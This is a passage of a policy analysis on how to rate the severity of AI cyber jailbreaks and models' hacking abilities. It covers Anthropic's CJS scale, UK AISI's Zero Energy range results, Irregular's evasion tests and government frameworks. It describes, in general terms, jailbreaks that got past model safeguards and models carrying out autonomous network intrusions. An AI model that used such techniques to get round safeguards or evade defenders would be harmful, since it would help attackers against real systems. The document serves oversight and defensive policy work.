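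Officials also distrusted Anthropic for reasons that had little to do with severity. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were unhappy that Anthropic had expanded the list of organizations with access to Mythos, which included a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. A shared severity scale might have narrowed the argument over Amazon's finding, but it would not have resolved the concern about who had access to Mythos.

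### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. That month, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* If some jailbreaks will always get through, a government needs a way to decide which ones justify action.

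On June 18, reports emerged of a possible deal that included a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak was dangerous. The government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time making sure the model had "alignment" with US interests.

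Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The new filter also interrupts more ordinary programming work, a drawback Anthropic accepted in order to block something it still considered routine defensive work.

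### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic announced on June 30 that it was drafting a severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. It had published the details of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale by July 3, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) described them. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
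|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools already do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speedup for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Much skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
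| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on what the output adds to an attacker's knowledge of computer security, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using AI models. A jailbreak could therefore be very hard to operate but produce work that impresses an expert, or be very easy to operate but help only beginners. The capability gain score goes down if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful parts.

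Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were four times as serious, for example, a Critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a Low one.

Manion's objection to CVSS, that it does arithmetic on rankings, also applies to adding scores on this scale. Adding makes some sense if a scale is logarithmic. If each point on an axis stood for a fourfold increase in risk, adding two points would multiply the risk by sixteen. But Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", and nobody has shown that a point of discoverability represents as large an increase in risk as a point of capability gain.

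The axis scores are added together unless capability gain is zero. In that case the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public, works on every target and succeeds at the first attempt. With a capability gain of one, the other three axes all count, so the difference between zero and one can matter far more than any other point on the scale. Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about this difference in June.

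After the calculation, assessors may raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, the jailbreak cannot be fixed soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others. In CVSS, by contrast, later stages usually lower the base score.

The rule stops a developer from lowering the level once the total is known. It gives less protection before that, because most of the judgment goes into the four scores. It is also unclear whether assessors can raise the level of a jailbreak that stopped at zero. Moussouris argued that the behavior Amazon found "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. She meant this as a reason to leave the behavior alone, but under the draft, the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise the level.

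Discoverability creates an awkward incentive for researchers. Posting a jailbreak online instead of reporting it in confidence pushes its score up. The higher score fairly reflects the danger, since more people can use a public technique, but a researcher who thinks a developer has underrated a finding could get a higher rating by publishing it.

The levels do not yet have deadlines like those CISA attaches to software flaws. For the most severe class of jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that someone is using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. None of the four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak, just as CVSS base scores don't measure whether anyone is exploiting a software flaw.

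### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic's imaginary Log4Shell jailbreak shows how these rules work at two different dates.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021. This puts capability gain above zero, so assessors score the other three axes and add up the total. They could then raise the level because the output is dangerous enough by itself.

In the present-day version, scanners already detect the flaw, so capability gain is zero. Assessors stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

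The CJS level of a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw could have fallen very quickly. A week before Apache published its record of the flaw on December 10, 2021, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a zero-day in software that companies all over the world were running. After that date, an attacker did not need an AI model to learn that the flaw existed. A CJS level therefore means little without the date of the assessment.

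Log4Shell is a convenient example because a single flaw is either known or unknown. A real jailbreak gives access to an ability, which assessors have to judge from a sample of its output. Suppose a jailbroken model can find 100 flaws in a company's software, and public tools can find 95 of them. An assessor who checks ten at random has a 58 percent chance of seeing only flaws that public tools can find. The assessor might then score capability gain as zero, even though an attacker would want the five flaws that public tools miss.

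### Added harm or a developer's defense

A severity scale without a moving baseline would quickly become useless. Any competent model would keep a high rating for finding flaws that free scanners also find, and companies would spend their time blocking abilities that attackers already have. This would also hurt defenders, who use the same abilities to repair software. The security experts who signed the June letter, none of whom worked for Anthropic, made this argument.

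*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also takes account of what attackers could already do. One of its criteria ranges from harmless or "already-available capabilities" to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. CNAS published the paper on June 26, four days before Anthropic announced its axes. CNAS has no model of its own to defend, so its use of this criterion is good evidence that considering attackers' existing capabilities is more than a developer's excuse.

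But the draft also turns Anthropic's side of the June dispute into a rule. The company had argued that the jailbreak was not serious because weaker models could do the same. A few weeks later, it proposed a scale on which a jailbreak is rated zero if assessors accept that argument. When the government treated Amazon's finding as a threat to national security, the finding would probably have been rated CJS-0, or "Informational", on this scale.

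Developers also help to set the baseline. At least five of the models in Anthropic's June comparison were its own. When a company releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, a jailbreak of its next model is less likely to score above zero for finding the same kind. Rivals' releases move the baseline too, so the least careful developer could lower jailbreak ratings for every developer. The Frontier Model Forum's worry about "risk creep" in capability thresholds also applies here, and in 2025 the Forum suggested that the industry might need a common approach to choosing baselines.

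It is also unclear whether assessors should count what a rival model does only after being jailbroken. If they do, two companies could each excuse a jailbreak by pointing out that the other's jailbroken model does the same. In June, Anthropic made the stronger argument that other models could find the flaws without a bypass. The draft counts scanners, public exploit tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources", a phrase that leaves room for dispute.

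Two models that can produce the same output also may not be equally useful. A weaker model might need fifty attempts, or an expert to choose among its answers, while a stronger one succeeds on the first try. Anthropic reported that other models "could" identify the vulnerabilities but gave no success rates or costs.

A moving baseline still seems right for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak. Its main weakness is that the developer can choose what to compare its model with. Naming the tools, recording the date and publishing success rates would make the comparison easier to check. CNAS would go further and have two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry.

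### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group to which the four named drafters belong, took up the idea in the fall. Its *Publications* included no jailbreak scale in early September. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the group was proposing a CVSS-style rating system that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy.

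| What the criterion covers | Anthropic's July draft | Forum's version, in Ferreira's report | CNAS proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to the attacker | Capability gain | Capability gains | Unlocks |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Scope | Universality |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate criterion |
| Access to the technique | Discoverability | None named | Diffusion |
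| Whether it lasts through long tasks | No separate axis | None named | Depth |

The first three criteria closely match Anthropic's. Ease of deployment might also cover discoverability, since a public technique is easier to use. But similar names do not show that the Forum kept the stop at zero or the rule that judgment can only raise a level. Those two rules affect the result more than the names.

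The CNAS proposal includes a "depth" criterion, which neither industry version names. It covers whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, for a whole conversation or for an agent carrying out a long task. Anthropic's breadth axis covers some of this, because a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to work at every stage of an attack, but a separate criterion would be clearer. The spying group GTG-1002 was dangerous largely because it kept an agent working through most of an operation, which a jailbreak that worked for only one answer would not have allowed.

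The move to the Forum could bring in OpenAI and Meta, two members that Anthropic had not named among the drafters. It does little to address the objection to developers writing the scale, since every member is a developer.

### AIVSS, an older and broader project

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common security risks in web applications, was already working on an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS had reached version 0.8 by July 2026, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author is a founding member of the AIVSS project.

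AIVSS covers security flaws in AI systems generally, including data poisoning (an attacker corrupting what a model learns from) and agents that act against their owners' wishes. It started with the main risks of AI agents. Like CVSS, it produces a numerical score and has an online calculator, but its developers have added a decision tree based on SSVC, the method behind CISA's new deadlines.

The founding members of AIVSS come from a wider range of organizations than the companies Anthropic named as drafters of the CJS scale. They include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, CISA, MITRE and JP Morgan, a bank that has to defend its own systems. The four named drafters, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, are also represented.

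AIVSS and the CJS scale both cover jailbreaks but have different purposes. Resilient Cyber criticizes Anthropic's criteria for leaving out what the jailbroken model can reach. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. The omission is serious if the victim is the company using the AI. It matters less when someone uses a jailbroken model to attack somebody else, which is the danger that started the June dispute. An attacker looking for flaws in a bank's software does not need the model to have access to the bank. AIVSS seems better suited to attacks on the company using the AI, and the CJS scale to attacks on others.

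### Who does the rating

Resilient Cyber also objects to who owns the CJS scale. The newsletter argues that if the companies being assessed maintain it, they will face the same doubts as software vendors that score their own flaws. It would prefer that OWASP or a similar body take over the work, and fears that otherwise each developer and regulator will invent a separate scale. Anthropic has invited other companies, academics, civil society and governments to comment on the draft, though this does not give them a vote.

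Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers listen to outside testers who report jailbreaks, but "contest severity" and decide for themselves when to fix a problem. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say that developers often grade reports by rubrics that outsiders can't see, so one company may rate a finding as extremely serious while another shows little interest in it.

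They argue that developers have a reason to grade jailbreaks low, because companies like to advertise how well their models resist attack. This is plausible, but researchers have reasons to grade them high, since a severe finding can bring money or attention. Neither side should make the final decision on a disputed grade.

Some companies give outside researchers little to dispute. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company, with redacted evidence that the model would give detailed help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Google excludes jailbreaks from its program for reporting security flaws, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks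 using a few examples, and that the buttons give researchers no way to describe a technique.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave do support the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work. They also praise Anthropic's new program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The program pays nothing, but it is open to anyone and does not require a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic's program for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons is far more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the June dispute, since they see no sign that cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous.

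A researcher can use a published scale to argue for a higher grade, but the scale doesn't specify who decides the grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. In the longer term, they want a separate organization to receive reports, grade them and pass them to every affected developer. University researchers took a step toward this in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Developers can still choose whether to respond to these reports.

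## Scales written by governments and independent testers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want someone other than the developer to settle disputes over jailbreaks. A government could do this, and the British government already tests AI companies' models for hacking ability through its AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the science ministry. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years.

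AISI has built detailed measures of what models can do, but it does not appear to have published its own levels for deciding which safeguards a company should apply.

### The UK institute's three measures

The simplest measure is a set of 95 short tasks in four difficulty tiers, testing skills such as attacking websites, breaking weak encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, passed 71.4 percent of the expert-level tasks on average, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent. Because the tiers compare a model with people of different skill, they suggest whom it could stand in for, but they don't measure how much damage it could do.

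AISI's second measure is the length of task a model can complete by itself, counted in the time a human expert would need. If a model succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks that take an expert an hour, its "time horizon" at 80 percent reliability is one hour. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the estimate was 4.7 months by February 2026, and that newer models then exceeded that trend too. The revision raised the implied annual growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

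The February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. A model with a higher limit can try more approaches, so the horizon depends partly on how much computing the tester pays for.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, because short tasks don't show whether it can keep an attack going. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute first adapted public hacking puzzles but found them too simple and unrealistic, with little to represent defenders' monitoring.

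One range, The Last Ones, is modeled on a kill chain and simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company network. AISI counts the steps completed, which distinguishes a model that fails at once from one that nearly finishes. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, Mythos Preview completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, though with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck. The later version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

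Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run network. After the first Mythos test, AISI cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quoted AISI as saying it could not "say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

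### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

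In earlier cyber ranges, the AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but it left none in Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit its own way through a network that experts have tried to secure.

AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on December 1, 2026.

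| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time to solve it | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with AISI's five months, but AISI spent those months building a network, not attacking one.

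Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models went beyond applying known techniques by forming hypotheses, testing them and making their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before, and it had expected the range to last much longer.

The institute published several caveats with the results, and they don't all point the same way:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with them.
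- Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security team watching, so it could not test whether the models would escape notice.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That left fewer ways in, but also less to search.

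AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might have got further with more time or better tools. Likewise, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with a larger allowance or different instructions.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts on this network, so even allowing for some luck, its true success rate there is probably at least 78 percent. But repeating the test on one network cannot show how often the model would succeed on others. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. It also plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, to measure breaking in separately from moving around.

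The National Cyber Security Centre responded with advice to organizations. In the centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### A public test of a company's label

AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. It cited one of the two ways to reach that level: given only a general goal, the models had devised and carried out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. This finding adds to OpenAI's own evidence on GPT-6 Astra, most of which concerned the other way, building zero-day exploits.

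The setup error weakens the claim a little, because a model that starts with a foothold has not done the whole attack. The security company Irregular also saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, yet in AISI's tests it solved Zero Energy every time it finished a run. Both findings can be true because Irregular and AISI tested different targets and "hardened" still has no fixed meaning.

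AISI checked OpenAI's own rating. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI released the model with a Critical rating on November 17, two weeks before AISI published. OpenAI gave the same rating to the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Thesis9, although it had rated the previous Sol model only High.

An outside check is valuable because a company has reasons to rate its own model too low or too high. A low rating spares it the cost of safeguards, while a high one can advertise how powerful the model is. AISI used the only published definition that came with a claim to test, and readers can compare its evidence with OpenAI's wording.

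The drawback is that a government institute has lent its authority to a level that one company wrote and is currently revising. If OpenAI changes what Critical means, AISI's statement will refer to an old definition. The label also doesn't apply to other developers. If AISI tested Anthropic's next model on Zero Energy, the result would apparently have no cyber threshold to support, because Anthropic has not published one. The NVD also gave official backing to an industry-designed scale, but it used the same CVSS formula for every software maker.

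UK AISI has moved closer to giving verdicts. When it and US AISI tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they warned readers not to treat the findings as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Supporting a Critical rating does not decide whether a model is released either, but the rating determines which safeguards OpenAI must have.

### Classified benchmarks in the United States

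The US government is also measuring models' hacking abilities, mostly in secret. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in July that federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking such models.

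The White House later gave a handful of technology companies an outline of the framework but did not publish it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led a letter asking for the details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release it.

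Testers have good reasons to keep their tests secret. A model can learn published answers in training, as Astra may have done with ExploitBench, and a realistic test might show attackers how to break into a real system. The case for hiding the levels is much weaker, because testers can publish them without revealing the tests. AISI, for example, described Zero Energy's design, results and costs without showing anyone how to break into a real company.

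Secrecy disadvantages both developers and the public. When officials imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, nobody outside the government could compare the jailbreak with a published standard. Outsiders would be no better able to judge a similar dispute under the new process.

The Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), publishes some of its work, including a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai makes the model, and anyone can download its weights. CAISI reports the model's success rates on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a collection of hacking puzzles. It also judges that GLM-5.2 is probably more robust than other downloadable models against agent hijacking, in which an outsider's hidden instructions take control of an AI agent.

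The public can read a US government assessment of a Chinese model's hacking skills, but not the benchmarks the government has prepared for the leading American models.

### Who sets the tiers in Europe

The European Union publishes its rules but lets companies set the severity levels. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Cyber offence is one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, along with loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

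The code defines cyber offence as the risk that a model will enable large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The definition covers models that lower barriers for newcomers and models that make attacks much more damaging. It therefore includes help to skilled attackers, which the Frontier Model Forum's two consensus thresholds largely leave out.

Each signatory then defines its own risk tiers and decides what it will accept. The tiers have to be measurable, but the code gives no numbers. One company could base a tier on the length of task a model completes and another on the money a model saves an attacker, and a regulator would have trouble comparing the two. The European Commission's AI Office can question a company's choices, but it starts from the company's draft.

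American states have taken the same approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that US and international rules repeatedly require developers to write a safety framework and keep it up to date. The stricter state bills failed, and the ones that became law were closer to what the industry already did. This kind of law is the easiest to pass, but it makes each company's own scale the one the law relies on.

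Advocates of tougher rules object to that. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no US law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the group and others, including Consumer Reports and Gleave's FAR.AI, asked for binding standards written by "the government, not AI companies" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

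*The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill from Rep. Trahan's office, defines catastrophic risk by the same figures as California's law: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The bill appears to add cyber to the list of weapons that a model must not help people develop, which could close the gap for a model that assists a human attacker. But nobody can count deaths or damage before an attack, so a regulator applying this definition would still need a way to tell which models could cause harm on that scale.

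### A hazard scale modeled on nuclear sites and laboratories

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy document, appeared in November 2026, hosted on the Washington Sun's website. It proposes a common hazard scale for AI, federal examiners inside the companies, safety standards for military AI, and penalties for firms that conceal serious risks. The proposal reads like a politician's outline for legislation, but it names no author, sponsor or bill.

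Under this plan, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defense, intelligence, national security and health agencies would write the hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

The document takes two existing systems as models. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, based mainly on how much radioactive material they hold and whether an accident could cause serious harm beyond the site, across it or only close by. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses four biosafety levels to describe the precautions a laboratory takes, which depend on the microbe and the work being done with it. During the covid pandemic, for example, laboratories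 could run routine diagnostic tests at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus.

Biosafety looks like a better guide for cyber risk than nuclear inspection. An inspector can measure how much plutonium a building holds, but a model's hacking ability changes with its tools, instructions and computing power. The biosafety approach would also let agencies set different precautions for different uses of the same model, such as lighter ones for finding flaws in a company's own code and much heavier ones for unsupervised attacks on a test network.

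Testing the levels against real incidents is the best idea in the document. But there may be too few serious AI incidents for a precise test, and companies do not always report them.

Six months is fast for a government standard but slow relative to how quickly models are improving. If AISI's February estimate of the growth rate held, models would be completing tasks about 2.4 times as long by the time the agencies published as at the start of the six months, and a level defined by a particular test could already be out of date. The proposal also does not name CISA, although CISA has years of experience attaching deadlines to severity levels.

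### Irregular and the market for tests

Whoever writes the severity levels will probably depend on private companies for some of the tests. SpecterOps has already helped AISI build Zero Energy. Irregular works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as with governments. In late June, Irregular released a benchmark that measures whether a model can run its own code on a remote machine, gain greater control over that machine and reach a restricted network.

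Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how quickly the easier tests stop being informative.

| Irregular's tests of single skills | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Evasion is the only one of these skills with room left to improve, and GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at it than its predecessor. Zero Energy also could not test evasion properly, because no defenders were watching. So the public evidence is weakest on whether staff at a bank or hospital would notice an AI attacker in time, which might be the question those institutions care about most.

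Irregular has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, because they are also its partners and presumably some of its customers. Software vendors have a similar reason to give their own flaws low severity scores. In its Astra report, Irregular still concluded that attackers using the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems". But a tester that needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model is in a weaker position than an inspector with a legal right of access.

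OpenAI cited Irregular's scores, but no government appears to have adopted Irregular's categories as official levels. ExploitBench has come closer to being a shared measure, since both OpenAI and CAISI use it. It can still rank models like GLM-5.2, but because Astra scored 100 percent, it cannot measure how much better the next model is.

David Slater, a co-founder of the testing company Armadin, told Axios that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless" by late 2025. His company's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Slater sells a competing service, so he has an interest in saying this, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index also found that tests meant to stay difficult for years were lasting only months. Slater wants new tests to measure the effort and cost of long attacks in realistic settings, and AISI's figures for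 Zero Energy are a step in that direction.

### Capability and risk

Even a perfect test of hacking ability would not show how much danger that ability adds. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation from the main US scientific advisory body, covers both capability and risk in a short chapter called "Measuring Risk and Capability". FIRST similarly distinguishes severity from risk for CVSS.

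*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests a way to connect them. Carter Musheno, an intern there, pictures a harmful outcome as a gate and an attacker's resources as a ladder. A government's ladder already has rungs such as money, staff and expertise, while a beginner's has very few. An AI model adds rungs to both, but how much they help depends on how many each attacker still needs. Musheno wants CAISI to coordinate tests that compare what beginners, experts, organizations and states can do with and without a model.

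Such tests would be slow and expensive, since they need many people as well as a model, but they would come much closer to measuring uplift, which several companies' thresholds depend on. An intelligence agency that could already break into a network like Zero Energy might save a few weeks by using GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas a beginner might gain an ability that would otherwise take years to learn. AISI's reported results compare the models only with each other, so they can't show how much the agency or the beginner would gain.

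## Whether inherited categories distort AI safety thresholds

Software security has at least one distorted rule on record. Under CISA's 2019 deadlines, US agencies spent part of their time fixing highly rated flaws that nobody was attacking. AI thresholds could go wrong in similar ways if their authors kept habits of thought from the older scales:

- Unit: scales built for single flaws may miss the harm from many minor ones, or from speed and volume.
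- Person: thresholds based on what beginners gain may miss what experts gain.
- Baseline: if severity depends on what is already available, each release can lower the rating of the next.
- Label: a shared word such as "Critical" may make ratings look comparable when they are not.

Here, a distortion is demonstrated if published definitions or actual ratings already produce it, and only plausible if it depends on how someone might apply a definition.

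### "All severity levels" and "critical" zero-days

OpenAI's Critical level refers to zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". The phrase dates from the company's 2023 framework, and OpenAI kept it in the 2025 revision. It used the phrase again in the top tier of its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules. OpenAI does not define the phrase in any of the three documents.

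OpenAI's threshold refers to exploits of all severity levels, which probably means "up to and including the worst". Anyone who works with CVSS, however, will think of Low, Medium, High and Critical. On that reading, a model that built only exploits rated 9.8 would not qualify, because it must also be able to exploit minor flaws. The likelier reading still leaves unclear whether assessors should rate each flaw or the whole chain. If a model took over well-defended systems by combining flaws that each rate Medium, they would find something severe only if they rated the chain.

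The phrase seems to have made little difference so far. OpenAI quoted it in August 2026, when the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 but left the phrase out of its summary of the threshold.

Meta also uses an old severity word, "critical", but defines it. One of the dangerous outcomes Meta lists is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 revision of Meta's policy, defines a flaw as critical if exploiting it would plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss, but does not put a figure on "significant". This definition differs from that of CVSS, where critical means a score of 9 or more. Heartbleed, which exposed the memory of many web servers, never scored that high but could well meet Meta's definition.

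There is better evidence that AI companies borrowed from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's earlier framework in setting its criteria for which dangers to track. Both companies look for harms that are plausible, extremely severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

### Many small flaws

The last of those criteria suits a single disaster better than damage that builds up slowly. Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually" and leaves them to its other safety processes.

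Legal definitions can have the same problem. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, like California's law, uses a figure of $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Suppose attackers use a model to break into 20,000 small firms and each firm loses $100,000. The losses total $2 billion, but each break-in falls far below $1 billion. The campaign would meet the legal definition only if a regulator counted it as one incident. OpenAI gives the figure as an example of a systemic risk, so its assessors could still consider the campaign.

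The cyber thresholds at OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft account for volume better than this worry suggests, and none simply copies a scale for single flaws. OpenAI explains its High level partly by the danger of "automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". Meta describes an intrusion that links several techniques and costs much less than it would without frontier AI. Microsoft mentions chains of zero-day exploits.

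The tests still rely partly on single flaws, though. Meta's sample test for a High rating on its zero-day outcome requires a model to produce a working exploit for one critical vulnerability in popular software. A model that found 500 moderate flaws might never produce such an exploit, but it could still earn the rating through Meta's network test, which requires it to complete a simulated company intrusion without setting off an alert in at least one of ten attempts.

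A model that breaks into a network undetected in 5 percent of attempts has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts at a single test network, so the test would probably miss it. If attackers tried the same model once on each of 10,000 similar networks, it would get into about 500 undetected. Testing it on three networks, with ten attempts at each, would reduce the chance of missing it to 21 percent. Meta offers these tests as examples and can add others, so this distortion is plausible rather than certain. Nobody has shown that it produced a wrong rating.

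### Experts at the keyboard

The Frontier Model Forum's summary of company policies and most of Microsoft's levels emphasize beginners, while OpenAI's and Meta's cyber thresholds do not specify how skilled the attacker is. OpenAI's thresholds may instead not cover an expert who uses a model as a very fast assistant, because both of its examples of a High model involve automation and its routes to Critical leave little or no room for human direction.

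*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this objection in 2025, warning that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated their work. The framework can be read more generously, because OpenAI wrote that a High model removes bottlenecks "including by" automating attacks, which would make automation an example rather than a requirement. In December 2025, OpenAI also described High models as ones that could build zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. That description covers human teams, but OpenAI put it in an announcement and left the framework's wording unchanged.

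The same critique offers a reason for calm. Small-scale misuse will probably happen first, somebody will notice, and a company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own service. This is reassuring about amateurs, but an intelligence agency will try hard to stay unnoticed, and no company can withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights.

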